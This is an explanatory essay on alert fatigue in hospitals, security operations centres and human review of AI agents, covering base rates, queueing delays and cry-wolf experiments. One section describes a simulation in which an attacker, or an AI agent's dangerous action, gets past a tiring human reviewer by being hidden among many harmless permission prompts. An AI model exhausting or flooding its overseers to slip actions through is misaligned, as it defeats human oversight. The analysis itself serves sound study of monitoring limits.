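# Alert fatigue as evidence on the limits of human monitoring capacity

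## What alert fatigue is and what congestion would mean

Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts respond to them more slowly, less well or not at all. An alert is any signal from an automated system that is meant to make a person look at something. Hospitals call it an alarm, and people who review the output of AI systems often call it a flag. Nurses, security analysts and control-room operators all receive alerts, most of which turn out to need no action, and eventually someone misses one that does. The term does not specify a cause. People may miss alerts because they have run out of time, because they have learned from earlier false alarms to distrust new ones, or because their concentration has worn down.

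### From sensor to decision

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes a neonatal intensive care unit in the Netherlands where each infant has a private room and one nurse usually looks after two infants. A sensor measures the oxygen saturation of the infant's blood, averaged over ten seconds. If the average falls below 80 per cent and stays there for another ten seconds, the system raises a critical alarm on the monitor in the room, at a central post and on the nurse's handheld device. The nurse, who may be busy with the other infant, decides whether to walk over based on the handheld, knowledge of the child's condition and perhaps a glance at the trace on the central post.

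A low response rate to alarms is not by itself evidence of fatigue. In one unit, when critical alarms sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds in 26 per cent of cases. But the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so many had ended before anyone could have got there. In a questionnaire, the unit's nurses did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle.

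A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that each SOC handled alerts in much the same way. Firewalls, intrusion detectors and servers send alerts and logs to a central system, which converts them to a common format, links related events using rules the staff have written, and sends a prioritised alert to an analyst. The analyst checks whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the machine, often following a written playbook, and decides whether the threat is real.

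*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three tiers of analysts. Junior analysts do the triage, quickly sorting alerts into those to pursue and those to drop. A second group investigates the alerts that the first escalates (passes up for a decision), and a third looks for threats that raised no alert. Staff who tire of a noisy rule can also add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in a given circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) stresses that narrowing a rule in this way changes it permanently, whereas triage only disposes of alerts that already exist.

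In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct an intrusion from the records of an American supercomputing centre. On 10 November 2021 an attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database, downloaded three files, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The intrusion produced about 1,100 alerts before analysts cut the server off, and 1,069 of them were for a single type of login attempt. An analyst who recognises such a burst can deal with all of it at once, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of decisions.

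### Kinds of alert, and why the percentages disagree

In a false alarm, the event did not happen. For example, a sensor slipped or a rule matched harmless traffic. An actionable alarm is correct and calls for someone to act. Other alarms are correct but not actionable, such as one for a dip in oxygen that corrects itself. The security counterpart is the benign trigger, an alert that matched its rule correctly but has a legitimate explanation. A typical example is an alert about an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Some alerts are hard to classify. One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

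The proportion of alarms counted as false depends greatly on the categories used. In *Intensive care unit alarms* (Siebig, Kuhls and colleagues, 2010), a physician judged 5,934 alarms from video recordings. About 40 per cent were technically false, and only 15 per cent were clinically relevant. The other 45 per cent were correct but unimportant, and counting them as false raises the false alarm rate from 40 to 85 per cent. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* (Borowski, Siebig and colleagues, 2011) adds an "advisory" class for correct alarms that need no immediate action but that a clinician would still want to have.

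Published summaries often do not separate false alarms from correct alarms that need no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the share of monitor alarms that are false at 86 to 99.5 per cent. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* gives 80 to 99 per cent for alarms that are false "and/or clinically insignificant", and *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* gives up to 99 per cent for those that are false or non-actionable. Nearly the same numbers appear under three labels, so a reader cannot tell how often the equipment was wrong. The title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues comes from an analyst who called 99 per cent of alerts false positives, but on closer questioning most such alerts proved to be benign triggers. Real attacks that failed are also hard to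 classify in security records, and Yang and colleagues count them separately from successful attacks and false positives.

Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite an international standard that calls an alarm actionable if an intervention would be expected within a set time. To label millions of alarms from hospital records, they had to adapt this definition, and counted an alarm as actionable if staff did intervene, for instance by changing a drug dose. An alarm that a nurse wrongly ignored is therefore labeled non-actionable. Joshi and colleagues have the same problem because they treat a critical alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse came within 90 seconds. Such labels may serve well for training software, but they cannot reveal fatigue, because they attribute each missed alarm to a cause in the alarm rather than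 a lapse by staff.

The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that are false, and precision is the share that are true. The false alarm ratio differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. When dangerous events are very rare among everything watched (a very low base rate), a detector can have a tiny false-positive rate and still have a false alarm ratio close to 100 per cent.

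### Rivalry and congestion

An analyst cannot spend the same minute on two alerts. This is called rivalry, and it holds on quiet shifts as well as busy ones. Congestion occurs when each additional alert worsens the handling of the others because they share the same reviewers.

Suppose an analyst has ten minutes and each alert needs five. Two alerts fit, so there is rivalry but no congestion. A third brings the work to fifteen minutes. The analyst can examine two alerts and leave one, but if exactly one of the three is real and the analyst can't tell which beforehand, the real one goes unexamined one time in three. The analyst can instead give each alert three minutes and twenty seconds, but if the detail that shows an alert is real emerges only in the fifth minute, the analyst misses it every time. The analyst doesn't have to be tired or suspicious for this to happen, and the extra alert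 doesn't have to be false. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that too many true alarms can also cause alarm fatigue.

Triage can reduce the time that alerts require. If a one-minute glance at each alert were enough to pick out the real one, the analyst would spend three minutes glancing and five investigating, leaving two spare. So congestion depends on how long it takes to tell alerts apart as well as on how many arrive, and a thousand identical login alerts may take less attention than three puzzling ones. The time available for alerts is not fixed either. Nurses also have to feed patients and prepare drugs, and those in the Dutch unit reported that alarms interfered with their other duties.

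### Three explanations and what each predicts

Most definitions of alert fatigue combine several possible causes. Michels and colleagues reviewed 32 publications, found no agreed definition, and proposed one that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitisation. For SOCs, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a mixture of high volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure. Ndichu and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to measure, in which fatigue sets in when any of three quantities passes a tolerable level: the share of alerts that receive no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the loss of accuracy since the start of the shift. These are still symptoms, since alerts without a decision pile up both when analysts have no time and when they have stopped bothering.

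If congestion is the cause, the harm depends on the amount of work relative to the time available. Adding alerts of the same quality should do no harm until staff can no longer keep up, after which it should do real harm. Replacing some true alerts with false ones, while keeping the total the same, should make little difference unless the false ones take more or less time to clear.

The cry-wolf effect is a reduced response to alerts because earlier ones proved false, and it should appear even when people have time to respond. It depends on the proportion of alerts that are false, so doubling the number of alerts at the same proportion should leave the response rate roughly unchanged. People who distrust alerts may not feel fatigued by them. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had stopped relying on the record system's alerts because they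 were so poor, and reported "no fatigue" from them.

Attention decline is a fall in detection during a long or repetitive task, whatever the quality of the alerts. It should grow with time on the task and ease after a break, whereas distrust of the alerts should persist even after a night's sleep. An overloaded team also builds up a backlog over a shift, so late answers near the end are evidence of failing attention only if the queue was short.

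| Explanation | More alerts, same quality | Same number of alerts, lower quality | Longer shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Response worsens once the work exceeds the time available | Little change, unless false alerts take more or less time to clear | No change while staff keep up; growing delays if a backlog builds |
| Cry-wolf effect | Little change in the share of alerts answered | Response falls, even with time to spare | Little change, and no recovery after rest |
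| Attention decline | No firm prediction: extra alerts may tire people or keep them awake | No direct change | Detection falls, and recovers after a break |

Few studies change the number of alarms without also changing the share that are actionable. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants respond to alarms in a simulated ward. Half received 18 alarms and addressed 69 per cent of them, while the other half received 11 and addressed 87 per cent. But the seven alarms that the researchers removed were all non-actionable, so the actionable share also rose, from 8 in 18 to 8 in 11. The higher response rate could reflect lighter work or better alarms. It could even be a result of the arithmetic, since 69 per cent of 18 is about twelve alarms and 87 per cent of 11 is between nine and ten,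 so both groups could have answered all eight actionable alarms and some of the rest. Participants with fewer alarms also made fewer errors, which is harder to explain this way, but that result does not separate volume from quality either.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, came closer to testing rival causes. They examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than a million reminders and some 326,000 drug alerts. Under their overload hypothesis, clinicians would accept fewer alerts as work, complexity and uninformative alerts increased, whereas under their desensitisation hypothesis, acceptance of a new alert would peak early and then fall over the following months. In a model that included both the number of reminders and the share that were repeats, the likelihood of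 acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10 per cent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients and visits in a year made no difference. Of the six new reminders with enough data, only the one for influenza vaccination showed acceptance peaking early and then falling, and the season probably explains that.

Congestion within a visit would produce the first of these results. The second looks more like distrust of uninformative alerts, though repeated alerts also take up time, and the study's term "overload" covers both. The null result for annual workload is weak evidence against congestion, since a clinician with more visits in a year may simply have worked more days. A stronger objection is that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, when the two should have competed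 for the same minutes. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take. That may be right, but an unmeasured difference could equally explain the 30 per cent figure.

Each cause of alert fatigue calls for a different remedy. Adding staff relieves congestion because it gives the team more time to handle alerts. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes central stations where technicians sort alarms for nurses, and notes that many hospitals do not staff them full-time because of the labour cost. But if nurses ignore alarms because most have been false, technicians watching the same screen will soon ignore them too, and only better alerts will help. If attention declines during long watches, shorter watches or more varied work will help, but a more precise detector or a larger team working the same long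 watches will not. Removing false alerts both frees time and rebuilds trust, so a hospital can benefit from it without knowing which was lacking.

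## Models of false alarms and limited review time

Mathematical models of alert handling show how much neglect can arise even when nobody is careless. The simplest use only probabilities to explain why most alerts are false. Others also account for the reviewer's time or fatigue, or the motives of whoever sends the alerts.

### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

Precision depends on the base rate b, the false-positive rate f and the detection rate d, which is the share of dangerous events that set off an alert. True alerts make up b × d of all events and false alerts (1 − b) × f, which gives a form of Bayes' rule:

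precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a security system monitors 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. It detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. The staff receive 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the precision, the share of alerts that are true, is under 2 per cent. Detecting all 20 attacks would raise the precision only to about 2 per cent. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0018 per cent, more than fifty times lower.

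In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to a small computer installation with one security officer, who had other duties. The machines produced 1,000,000 log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions, so the base rate was the same 20 in a million. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

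Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore every alarm if precision was low, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. He did not argue that the officer would run out of time. He inferred this cry-wolf effect, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, from studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had run comparable experiments in computer security. On his reading of those studies, most operators would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

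In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) applied the same arithmetic to analysts' workload. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37 per cent of them produces some 443,000 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can examine twelve an hour, each shift needs about 37,000 analysts. But the calculation treats every packet as a separate decision, even though a single connection contains many packets. The supercomputing centre's burst of more than a thousand login alerts shows how much grouping related alerts can reduce the work. Erbacher mentions the common reply that analysts can dismiss most false alerts at a glance, but objects that nobody has validated it.

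Published detector results are hard to put into the formula because researchers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Erbacher found some papers that define it as the false-positive rate, others that define it as the share of alerts that are false, and some that use it for the share of attacks missed. In the example above, these three rates would be 0.1, 98 and 10 per cent.

Reviewing the example's 1,018 daily alerts at twelve an hour would take about 85 hours, or eleven analysts working eight-hour shifts. A low base rate can therefore lead to both congestion and distrust.

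### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Checking an alert costs time, and it prevents a loss only if the alert is true. It pays on average when

precision × loss avoided > cost of checking

With 18 true alerts in 1,018, checking them all is worthwhile only if catching an attack saves more than about 57 times the cost of one check. If a check takes $10 of an analyst's time, the threshold is about $570. Many intrusions would cost far more than that, so low precision alone seldom justifies ignoring security alerts. A brief dip in a baby's blood oxygen is different. If it ends before the nurse can arrive, the visit prevents no harm and isn't worth making, however quick it is.

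Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, used the fable to compare the cost of answering an alarm with the cost of losing sheep. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering a cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, and the villagers should come even though up to nine in ten cries could be false. In the story they stop coming after two or three false alarms, so by this account they demand more precision than the stakes require.

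People following the rule would stop checking alerts once precision fell below some level, so a drop in response as precision falls does not by itself show that they have become irrationally distrustful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms, and their flying improved at the same time, as one would expect if they had shifted effort from the alerts to flying, where it was more useful.

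Whether a doubtful alert is worth checking also depends on how busy the reviewer is. Spending five minutes on it matters little on a quiet shift, but when twenty other alerts are waiting, that time could be spent on them, so a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence before checking an alert. A backlog can thus produce behaviour that looks like distrust of the alerts. The analyst may also bear the effort of checking while the employer bears most of the loss from a missed attack, so neglecting alerts can be reasonable for the analyst but harmful to the employer.

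Roulston and Smith also asked what a forecaster should do if the public responds less as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the usual rule is to warn at almost any probability. In this model, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, because warning at lower probabilities would reduce compliance too much.

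The advantage of warning less often varies. When the cost was one hundredth of the loss and the public was mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold from 1 to 30 per cent cut the expected cost by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant, the saving was under 5 per cent, because people acted only on near-certain warnings and the forecaster could rarely issue them. Intrusion detection looks more like the second case. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curves for convenience and say that the true relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

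### Queues and the delay that one alert causes others

The decision rule treats each alert on its own, while a queueing model also accounts for the other alerts that need the reviewer's time. The standard version has one reviewer and alerts that arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. Each alert takes an average of 1/μ hours to handle, so the reviewer handles μ alerts on average in an hour of continuous work. The model assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the expected time remaining on an alert is the same however long the reviewer has already spent on it.

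Let W be the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review. The average number of alerts present is then λW, a relation that queueing theorists call Little's law. A new alert has to wait for those to be finished and then for its own review, each taking 1/μ on average. Hence W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to

W = 1/(μ − λ)

If the reviewer can handle six alerts an hour, W, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, is 20 minutes when three arrive each hour, 100 minutes at 5.4 and 200 minutes at 5.7. The reviewer has spare time in all three cases, but delays build up because random arrivals come in clumps and the reviewer cannot save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next clump. At six arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit.

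The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Congestion Pricing and Queueing Theory* (2006), which use airports as an example, divide the delay from one more arrival into the arrival's own delay, which is internal, and the delay it causes all others, which is external. For the single reviewer, the external part is λ × dW/dλ, or λ/(μ − λ)².

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to finish an alert (W) | Extra delay to other alerts, per added alert |
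|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes | 15 hours |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 minutes | 63 hours |

At 5.4 arrivals an hour, each extra alert adds about 15 hours of delay, summed over the other alerts, in addition to its own 1.67 hours. These figures are rates of change and hold only for small changes in the arrival rate. An increase from 5.4 to 6.4 alerts an hour would exceed what the reviewer can handle. A rise to 5.5, which is one extra alert every ten hours, lengthens the average time per alert from 100 to 120 minutes.

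The effect of a delay depends on what happens during the wait. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf), compares the average wait for a human decision with the time in which the action can still be undone. In its worked example, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if a manager doesn't respond within ten minutes. A reviewer who can handle six requests an hour and receives three is idle half the time, but requests still wait an average of ten minutes before review begins.

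Adding staff greatly reduces delays at first. *SARC* gives a formula for several reviewers who share a queue. At 5.4 arrivals an hour, it implies that a second reviewer cuts the average time from 100 minutes to about 13. If arrivals then double, the average rises to about 53 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns the review of AI output, observes that hiring raises capacity at best in proportion to the number of people hired, while the load can grow at a compound rate. If it does, a one-off increase in staff only postpones the overload.

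The single-reviewer formula also assumes that alerts are handled in order of arrival and that each gets a full review. Real reviewers take urgent alerts first, rush some, and skip others. A team that rushes may have short queues and still be overloaded, because the overload leads to missed attacks that records of response times would not show.

### Why senders produce too many messages

Someone who adds a detection rule may get the blame if an attack goes unnoticed, but doesn't usually bear the 15 hours of delay that an extra alert can cause. Because they weigh the benefit of an alert against almost no harm to themselves, they keep adding alerts after the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

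*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that queues become overcrowded even when the people who join them suffer the delays themselves. Each customer sees the queue and joins if the reward for being served exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose the reward is worth ten times the cost of waiting through one average service, and customers arrive as fast as the server can work. Self-interested customers join until ten are present, but their combined benefit is greatest if newcomers turn away once there are four. A toll or a limit on queue length can bring the number down. People who write detection rules do not wait in the alert queue, so its delays do not discourage them from adding more rules.

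*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models junk mail and telephone sales, and lets the consumer decide how much attention to give. Firms differ in the profit they would make if a consumer examined their message, but all pay the same cost to send one. The consumer cannot judge a message before opening it. If firms send n messages and the consumer opens φ of them at random, each message has a φ/n chance of being opened. Firms send messages until the least profitable sender's expected profit, φ/n times its profit from an examined message, just covers the cost of sending. No sender considers that its message lowers the other messages' chances of being opened.

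The consumer opens messages until the effort of opening one more equals the average benefit of those received. If additional messages are as useful as the earlier ones, the consumer opens the same number however many arrive, and attention behaves like a fixed supply. If they are less useful, the consumer opens fewer. Suppose a consumer opens all ten of the good messages that arrive. When ten poor ones are added, the average benefit falls, and the consumer opens only five of the twenty. A good message's chance of being read drops from 100 to 25 per cent. Crowding alone would have reduced it to 50 per cent, and the consumer's lower expectations account for the rest.

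Anderson and de Palma identify four losses from congestion: the cost of sending messages that nobody opens, the effort of reading unwanted ones, the benefit the consumer misses, and the profit senders miss on those same messages. A small charge for sending reduces the total loss by driving out the least profitable messages. If these were also the least useful to the consumer, the consumer starts opening more. Without congestion, a small subsidy for sending helps instead, because senders ignore the benefit to readers and send too little. These results still hold if the consumer can sort messages roughly before opening them.

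For alerts, the nearest equivalent of a charge on messages might be a quota for each team that writes detection rules. The benefit of a charge depends on senders cutting low-value messages first. An advertiser probably profits more from messages that interest the customer, but a team that sends alerts to avoid blame may cut the useful ones first. In a version of the model where unwanted calls are a nuisance, too many people opt out of all calls because they ignore what the senders lose. An analyst who silences a whole category of alerts may likewise give too little weight to the organisation's loss from a missed attack.

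### Reports that stop distinguishing cases

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) analyses banks that must report suspected money laundering to the government. American law fined banks for failing to report transactions that proved to be laundering, but not for reporting innocent ones. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receive an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government cannot see the signal, so it can base its investigation only on whether the bank filed a report.

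Suppose that one transaction in ten is criminal and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, it reports 18 per cent of them and half its reports are correct. An unreported transaction has only about a 1 per cent chance of being criminal, so the government can focus on the reported ones. If the bank reports everything, a reported transaction has a 10 per cent chance of being criminal, which the government already knew without the reports.

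If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring. A moderate fine can make it monitor and report only suspicious cases, provided that reporting is expensive enough compared with monitoring. A high fine makes it report everything. So as fines increase, the share of laundering that the government prosecutes first rises and then falls back to its starting level. The public is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank spends money on monitoring and reporting that give the government no information. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, and argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and each dollar of fine will affect the bank more.

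The model contains only one transaction, so investigators never have to divide their time among reports. More reporting does harm because investigators can no longer use a report to tell a suspicious case from an ordinary one. Hiring more investigators would not solve this problem. Their distrust is justified, since they correctly judge how little they can learn from a report.

As evidence, Takáts notes that fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the theory, but it is a single national trend with one turning point, and a change in prosecutors' priorities could have produced the same pattern.

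By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. More pressure to report therefore does not always dilute the reports, at least at the levels Italian banks faced. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, add that greater accuracy can reduce deterrence, so a system with fewer useless reports may also discourage fewer criminals.

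### A reviewer whose reliability falls with load

None of these models contains a reviewer who gets worse at the work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds one in a simulation of a person who approves or rejects the actions of an AI coding agent. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest as permission prompts. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action is

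r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C, the reviewer's capacity, is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer makes no mistakes. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent after forty more reviews. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th action and catches only one dangerous action in five from the 65th onwards.

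Turan ran the simulation on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold means the guard allows fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer approves more.

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
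|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions, well beyond that capacity. An exhausted reviewer still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, while every dangerous action the guard allows gets through. Escalating the other 45 does harm because many are harmless, and reviewing them tires the person before dangerous ones arrive. The result therefore depends on whether the guard's scores separate safe actions from dangerous ones, at least roughly. If the scores were random, the actions left out would be no more likely to be harmless than the ones escalated.

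An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the attack through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26 per cent stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it let the attack through 80 per cent of the time.

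Turan calls the problem one of capacity, and the model does show congestion in the sense used here, because additional prompts worsen the handling of later ones. But the model does not include time, so ten prompts tire the reviewer equally whether they arrive in a minute or over a day, and rest does not help. The share of false alerts does not affect reliability either, so the reviewer never learns to distrust the guard. The formula is closest to a description of attention decline, measured in reviews rather than hours.

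Turan assumed the fatigue curve and used no human data to choose its slope or floor. Turan states that the harm from escalating everything follows directly from the assumed curve and that confirming it would require a study of people. The model builds on work by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* also used simulated reviewers, but it based the general shape of its curve on psychological research. Accuracy first improves as the person warms up, then falls slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off.

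The penalty for escalating every action depends heavily on the floor. In the three example curves that Zhang and colleagues plot for image classification, accuracy levels off at 50, 60 or 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Turan's reviewer. A reviewer who tossed a coin over each action would stop half the dangerous ones, so Turan's tired reviewer approves almost everything. If reliability never fell below 70 per cent, a reviewer who was sent every action would miss at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones, fewer than the 42 per cent that are missed under Turan's best policy at a capacity of 25. The penalty would then be much smaller, and might disappear.

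## Laboratory experiments on false alarms

Experimenters can set the share of alarms that are true, which no hospital or SOC can do. In the usual design, students do an absorbing task on a computer while an unreliable alarm interrupts them. If they answer fewer alarms when a smaller share are true, and still have time to spare, distrust is a more likely cause than congestion.

### Answering about as often as the alarm is right

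Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that combined thinking with hand movements, during which they received alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Each alarm paired a green, yellow or red light with a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency. About 90 per cent of the students showed what psychologists call probability matching: they answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true they answered about a quarter. The other 10 per cent answered either all the alarms or none.

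Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell a true alarm from a false one. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, while one who answers three quarters of them at random is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The advantage of answering every alarm is even greater if missing a true alarm is worse than answering a false one. So the students did not weigh the consequences of each kind of error the way Roulston and Smith's ideal villagers would.

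Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, also reports that the students' response rates changed only modestly with the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm. This is weak evidence against congestion, since even the harder task may have left enough time to respond.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a continuous tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the warnings' precision (the share that were correct) was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, fast responses predominated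 at a precision of 39 per cent or more, and slow ones at 25 per cent.

Getty and colleagues calculated that these strategies were nearly optimal under the experiment's payments. Responding slowly to unreliable warnings can therefore be sensible, even though probability matching usually is not.

### When people can check the alarm

Nurses can check an alarm by looking at the baby and analysts by opening the log, but in some experiments people have only the alarm to go on. Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check matters in four experiments with 256 students in total.

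The students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a quality control point, and for each one the system either showed a green light or raised an alarm. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The alarm system always caught 80 per cent of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were bad, which by Bayes' rule set the precision at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. They told the students how reliable the alarm was and took away as many points for a missed bad container as for a needless rework.

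| Students | Time needed to check an alarm | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | One | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked almost all |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked more often than they ignored or complied |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most |

When the students could not check the alarms, their average response rate rose with precision, much as Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had found. But the average was misleading because most students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none, and it depended on how many did each. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten. The 35 also completed more orders than the students with more reliable alarms.

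The students who ignored the most alarms were receiving the fewest, so a high volume of alarms cannot explain this neglect. Given its error rates, the system would have raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a precision of 10 per cent and about 73 at 90 per cent.

Letting students check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored 90 per cent of them, and 98 per cent of decisions about alarms were correct. But checking took time away from the arithmetic task. When at most half the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 for those who could not.

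Nearly doubling the time a check took reduced checking only slightly. Adding a second extra task, in which students opened and closed valves to replace coolant, reduced it more. With this task, students ignored most alarms at a precision of 10 per cent, and three of the twelve ignored more than 90 per cent of them. At a precision of 30 per cent, checking was still their most common response. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss and Dunn (2000), who similarly found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

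The extra task did not change the alarms or how long a check took, so the neglect returned because the students were short of time. They neglected the alarms least likely to be true, which is a sensible way to handle a backlog. If they had simply been too late for some alarms, the neglect might have been more even. A shortage of time and low precision can therefore together produce neglect that neither would produce alone. The evidence is limited, because each precision level had only twelve students and the researchers compared separate experiments instead of assigning students from the same pool to light or heavy work.

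When 90 per cent of alarms were true, students readily acted on them without checking and accepted a 10 per cent chance of error. When 10 per cent were true, ignoring an alarm carried the same chance of error and the same penalty, yet students with only one other task checked nearly every time. This difference is harder to explain as good sense. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it worse to err by ignoring an alarm than by obeying one, or that the chemical-plant scenario made misses seem dangerous. Either way, some people will spend more time on unreliable alarms than the payoffs justify, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect.

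### Flying while watching for traffic

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied how people divide attention between alerts and other work. They ran two experiments, each with twelve student pilots. To simulate flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target in the middle of the screen. A small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. When an alert warned that an aircraft would come too close, the pilots had to click on it to route it away.

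The alert was about equally good at telling dangerous aircraft from safe ones in both experiments, but Wickens and Colcombe set it to warn more readily in one of them. When it warned less readily, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 aircraft. When it warned more readily, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms, and its precision fell from about 78 to about 70 per cent.

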